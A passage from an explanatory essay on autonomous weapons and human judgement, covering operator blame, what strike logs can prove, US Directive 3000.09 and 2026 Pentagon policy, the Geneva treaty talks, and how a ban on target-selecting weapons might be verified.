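One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks, yet less than two weeks after the accident the *Los Angeles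 Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they made bad decisions because they had bad information.

The operator in the ambulance case is in much the same position. The click is the last human act before four people die, and it is easier to describe in a headline than the 85 per cent threshold, the unread report and the lost message. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. It says that blaming that person would be unfair if the job demanded too much of them or gave them conflicting duties. An operator ordered to check every target carefully and also keep up with the queue faces both problems.

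*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm by teams of soldiers and AI, describes operators who understand what is happening but feel like cogs in the machine. It warns that taking the blame for a failure they did not fully control can itself cause moral injury.

Armed forces have an interest in this arrangement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the operator and the commanders above them, and not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The official is right about the software but leaves out the people who wrote it. The same article reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If that account is right, the last person to check the target could have looked carefully at the designated building and still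 had no way to know it was a school. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar complaint about civilian AI, where calling someone the "human in the loop" can shift liability from the provider to the user.

When the click is a formality, the operator can become a crumple zone, taking the blame for an attack they barely controlled. This is a serious objection to point-and-click control. But removing the operator doesn't guarantee fairer blame. It might direct attention to the commander and the ministry, who had more control, or it might let everyone blame the drone. An operator who has enough time and information to decide, and is free to refuse, is not a crumple zone and can fairly take some of the blame for a careless decision.

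### What a log can prove about a click

An investigator checking whether the operator was careless would start with the log. A good log records the time of the click, the account used, the software version, the target's label and its confidence score, and how long the target was on the screen. The investigator can use it to prove that a command came from a particular console and that the drone attacked the target someone had marked. The investigator can also use it to clear an operator, for example by showing that the console displayed the wrong vehicle.

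The log should save the picture as the operator saw it. If the link had a two-second delay, the drone's recording at the moment of the click shows a scene the operator had not yet seen. A red cross visible in the recording may not have been visible on the operator's screen. The clocks on the drone and the console also have to agree, or an investigator may conclude that the operator clicked before a warning appeared when the click came after it.

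No log can prove that somebody made a judgement. If the operator clicked half a second after the van appeared, there was almost certainly no real check. A click after 40 seconds is only weak evidence of care, because the operator may have been talking to a colleague. The log also does not show whether the operator felt free to refuse, or who clicked if the crew shared a password. An eye tracker would show where the operator looked, but people can look straight at a muddy red cross without recognising it.

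The army could ask operators to record a reason for each attack. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) proposes a similar practice for scholars who write with AI, who would give written reasons for individual decisions so that others can inspect what they understood and endorsed. A drone operator might choose from a short list of reasons, such as "gun visible" or "seen firing". This would take a second or two, and even a false reason would be a specific claim that an investigator could compare with the picture. Tired operators, however, would probably start choosing the first item on the list.

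Logs contain the least information when the machine has selected the target. A one-way attack drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, and if the link is down, it can't send a copy first. The base still has the order, the limits, the threshold and the software version. Investigators can use these records to judge whether the commander took a reasonable risk, but perhaps not to learn why the drone selected a particular van. Engineers could run the same software on reconstructed images of the van, but they would have to guess the lighting and viewing angle.

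The attacking army also holds the log, while the victims' side may have only wreckage, as in Zaporizhzhia. Sending a sealed copy of the log to an inspector outside the unit would make it harder to alter the record after a bad strike. The US Senate's version of this year's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS. But an army can report only the incidents it knows about, and if nobody inspects the burnt ambulance, the army may still have it recorded as a military truck.

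## Whether law should fix the human role

A court investigating a wrongful attack can apply only the rules that exist, and no treaty yet requires a person to choose the target. States have discussed new rules for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they gave themselves another two years. In the meantime, armed forces set their own policies. The US policy is public and detailed, but the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

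### What American policy requires

Under Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense must design its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

Its main safeguard is a senior review. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops can use it. Among other things, they check that the weapon is designed to finish its attacks within the area and time its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. This is close to the middle view, in which commanders set limits in advance.

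Some weapons don't need the senior review:

| Weapon | Do senior officials have to review it? | Must a person select or approve each target? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No | Yes |
| Drone with one setting for operator approval and another for attacking alone | Yes | Only in the first setting |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for a crewed ship | No | No |
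| Swarm that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | No |
| Swarm that finds and attacks people by itself | Yes | No |

The Directive treats the last two weapons alike. Its exemptions for defensive systems cover only attacks on equipment, so a swarm that targets people needs the full review. But the Directive does not forbid building one, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

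The Directive's purpose helps to explain this. The Pentagon's announcement of the current version, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, describes the aim as reducing failures that lead to unintended attacks. A weapon that reliably hits what its commander meant it to hit meets that aim, whether or not a person picked the target.

The phrase "appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some vagueness is reasonable, because a crew facing an incoming missile can't exercise the same judgement as one watching a parked truck. But the vagueness also makes it very hard to show that a commander exercised too little judgement.

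In public, the Pentagon promises more than this. An official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in an article that NDTV republished, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking the Directive. The official didn't explain which decisions are critical. The claim is hard to reconcile with Patriot and Aegis unless the critical decision is the one to switch them on. In that case, it is as weak as the "human involvement" that the Pentagon's spokesman promised during the dispute with Anthropic.

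### From a new doctrine to a new command

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused this demand. The policy makes the content of the law more important, because the Pentagon wants to be free to do anything the law does not prohibit.

In April, without announcing it, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. According to Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the document, a new chapter on the future contrasts today's systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon adds that the speed of war and its rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous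 systems".

The chapter is a forecast and authorises no weapon. In the doctrine, the Pentagon also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI without human oversight. It concedes that AI-assisted decisions need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them there. The official gave Bloomberg the assurance about a human in the loop in response to questions about this document. The assurance and the forecast can both be true, since the assurance concerns the present.

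President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and telling it to review the policy every year after that. He wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but he also wants AI systems to be controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition if a supervisor can monitor and stop it, even if the supervisor approves none of its actions.

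A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego sent Hegseth his objections. He worried that a rushed update would weaken testing or curtail human judgement, and that an enemy might trick hastily fielded weapons. He asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff working on civilian harm. He described the existing Directive as a set of rigorous procedures and asked what would replace them, but he did not ask for a ban or for a person at every strike.

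Outsiders will struggle to judge the replacement because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current rules to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop notes in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

The deadline was 3 September. As of 4 December, no new Directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version presumably still applies. The Pentagon may have finished a text without releasing it. It kept quiet about the April doctrine, and the president's memorandum also called for a classified annex.

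Congress could set the human role in law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn much of the Directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of its target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

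None of this requires a person to approve each target. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But its demand for supervision could rule out some weapons, depending on how lawyers read it. A drone that keeps hunting for targets after it loses its link to its operator has no supervisor, so an army could use it only if a link at launch were enough to count as supervision.

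The committee's draft fixes the human role in one case, prohibiting any use of autonomy or AI in decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Legislators evidently could have written a similar rule for drones but chose not to. That choice seems defensible for ship defences, but less so for weapons that search for people to attack.

The bill was still a committee draft when the association described it in its July/August issue. The draft would assign the Pentagon's testing office to check that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

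On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would speed up the adoption of drones across the armed forces. The command is still a plan, and *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for establishing it. The president can create a command under existing law, but the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support in Congress was doubtful.

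The Pentagon is going ahead anyway. An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, calls for a nominee to lead the command by 7 January. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

The memo's mission statement covers building cheap drones in large numbers and adapting them quickly, and leaves the choice of targets to other policies. But if an army buys thousands of drones without the screens, reliable links or operators needed for human approval, it will have a strong reason to oppose a later law requiring that approval, because its purchases will have made the law more costly to follow.

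### Two more years in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

Most states at the 2021 review conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for stopping them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate … possible measures" during ten days of meetings in 2022.

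The UN General Assembly has no such veto, though its resolutions don't bind states. In 2023, its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first UN resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* does not list the United States among the states that opposed the resolution or abstained.

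In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution that called for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as Hürriyet Daily News reports in *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The number of states in favor had hardly changed in three years, but this resolution asked for much more than the earlier one, so the American vote may reflect the new demand more than a change of mind.

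In September 2026, a group of government experts also reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports the agreement without giving its wording on human judgement and control, so it doesn't show how much of either the experts would require.

Ahead of the next review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador told reporters, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries agreed that regulation was needed, but the seven states did not get a mandate to negotiate.

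The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, after a night of bargaining. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the states settled on a softer one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives it as "develop", and CNA gives it as "elaborate".

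That word matters because states that agree to negotiate a protocol have accepted that they are writing law, while states that agree to elaborate an instrument could still end up with a voluntary declaration. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, responded to this kind of criticism by saying that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The agreement to draft something is a modest advance on 2021, when states agreed only to discuss "possible measures", but the same states can still block it in 2028.

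Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying *The Guardian*'s report. This suggests that even countries with a use for these weapons may be willing to regulate them.

### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. According to Anews, the treaty would restrict but not prohibit the development and use of all other autonomous weapons. The restrictions include limits on the type of target, the area and the time, like those a careful commander might set.

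A swarm that attacks any person carrying a rifle would fall under the second ban, even in an empty desert. A swarm that hunts rocket launchers in one valley for 30 minutes would probably be legal under the restrictions, because it targets the vehicles, even though they have crews. Even a swarm that attacked only tanks might fall under the first ban if its coordination emerged from the robots reacting to one another and its designers couldn't predict what it would attack.

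The ICRC's position on weapons that attack people is close to the first of the three main views, that a person should choose each target. Its position on weapons that attack objects is close to the middle view, so it is not asking for a person to choose every target.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, also wants two bans, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on those that people can't meaningfully control. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons. The two organisations might disagree about a drone that can't be recalled and attacks every radar in a large region for several days. The drone's behaviour could be quite predictable, but it would be hard to say that anyone meaningfully controlled it.

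The best reason for a special rule against weapons that pick out people is that people are hard to describe, as with the rifleman about to surrender. A ban would also restrict armies less than it first seems. The Ukrainian operator who praised Pasika's drones chose the targets himself, even though he was using the drones against massed infantry assaults, the obvious case for weapons that pick out people. The ban would hurt armies most when jamming cut the operator's link to the drones just as an assault began.

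Supporters of a treaty also want it soon. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could get hold of them. A treaty can't bind a criminal gang directly, but it could keep factories from making large numbers of these weapons, which armies might then lose or sell. Limiting production would be much harder once many armies own them.

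### The case against a treaty

The three governments named most often as opponents have not all explained themselves equally well in public.

In 2021 the United States proposed that states spend two years on a voluntary "code of conduct" instead of a treaty. Its 2026 documents contain a military reason for avoiding binding limits. The April doctrine includes the passage on speed, and in his June memorandum Trump complained that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". Neither document is about the Geneva talks, but the argument that an enemy won't hold back also applies to a treaty.

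In 2023, Russia's representative objected that the General Assembly's resolution was an attempt to undermine the work of the Convention's expert group. A single expert forum does have advantages, since it includes the main military powers. But the objection became much less convincing in November 2026. Diplomats reported that Russian complaints about procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings in the forum Russia preferred, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

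Israel abstained on the 2023 resolution and voted against the one in 2026. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) lists Israel among the arms-producing countries that opposed regulation but gives no reason for its position.

Opponents can also argue that existing law is enough, since it already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. But existing law doesn't settle how much of the judgement a person must make, which is what the 2026 dispute is about. A state could sincerely believe its swarm met every existing rule while another state considered the same swarm illegal.

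A better objection is that a new rule would be hard to word. A treaty that required "a human in the loop" would prohibit ship defences that have to fire within seconds, yet it would still allow a person to approve attacks without really deciding anything. The ICRC's version avoids banning ship defences because it would restrict weapons that attack objects rather than prohibit them. Empty approvals are harder to prevent, because every treaty that allows human approval would need a legal test for whether the person made a real decision.

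States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the Convention, without its consensus rule. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021 and pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. An outside process could include more supporters, since at least 35 of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October aren't members of the Convention. But the United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay away. Such a treaty might still influence what their allies buy, but it wouldn't stop Russia from attacking a market with drones.

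### When one setting makes the difference

If states agreed on a treaty requiring a person to approve every target, they would need a way to check that others were complying.

Auterion's chief executive says that a person checks each target in the company's system, but that the technology can work without this check. Two such drones could have the same motors, camera and computer, and differ only in whether the software waits for a person to click. Neither satellite images nor taking the drones apart would reveal that difference.

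An inspector who could read the software would be more likely to catch a violation. If an army had 10,000 drones and had secretly set 5 per cent of them to attack without approval, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the army could change the setting on every drone the day after the inspector left. A landmine ban is easier to verify because an army can't quickly replace a stock it has destroyed. Few armies would let a foreign inspector read their targeting software anyway, since an enemy could use it to design better decoys.

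Inspectors could examine attacks instead of drones. For example, each drone could send a sealed record to a neutral body before it struck, which would open the record only if somebody complained about the strike. The record could show that a click had arrived, but an army could cheat by having a program do the clicking.

The number of attacks might then reveal that an army's operators were not judging each target. If an operator needs 12 seconds to judge a target, 20 operators can judge at most 100 separate targets in a minute. If they appeared to approve 1,000 moving vehicles in that minute, either a machine was approving them or nobody was looking properly. This test wouldn't work for buildings, which operators could have chosen days earlier, or for small attacks, in which a few operators could plausibly have checked every target.

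Checking is easier within one country because the government can read its own software. The Directive already deals with part of the problem. Developers of a weapon with both settings can't avoid the senior review by promising to leave it on the setting that requires human approval. A big change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review, and commanders may not modify a weapon to avoid review. This seems the right approach, since a weapon's capabilities are easier to establish than its users' intentions.

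But a government that can inspect all its systems still has to do so. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten of the 300 or more AI projects at the Pentagon about the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). An office that helps teach staff about the guidelines was allowed ten employees but had filled only three posts by February.

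The survey covered only ten projects, some of which were at an early stage and not all of which were weapons. The guidelines are also advisory and have less force than the Directive. Still, the survey suggests that a law on the human role would need money and inspectors as well as a good definition.

A treaty can be useful even if it is hard to verify. No inspector can confirm in advance that soldiers will spare prisoners, but the rule still gives officers grounds to refuse an order to kill them and courts grounds to punish those who break it. A treaty on target selection could work similarly for armies that mean to obey it. It would do much less to reassure a government that expects its enemy to cheat, especially if the banned weapon is very useful. This favours a narrow ban on weapons that select people as targets over a rule that covers every target, because an army that obeyed the narrow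 ban could still use swarms to attack launchers and radars.

States could also write rules about things inspectors can see. They could limit how long a weapon may search or how many bombs it may carry, or require any armed drone that selects targets to have a working link so that a person can stop it. Wreckage without an antenna, like that in Zaporizhzhia, would then be evidence of a violation, though investigators would still have to show that the drone selected its own target. An antenna would be much weaker evidence that a person was supervising the drone, because an operator who could have stepped in may not have been paying attention.
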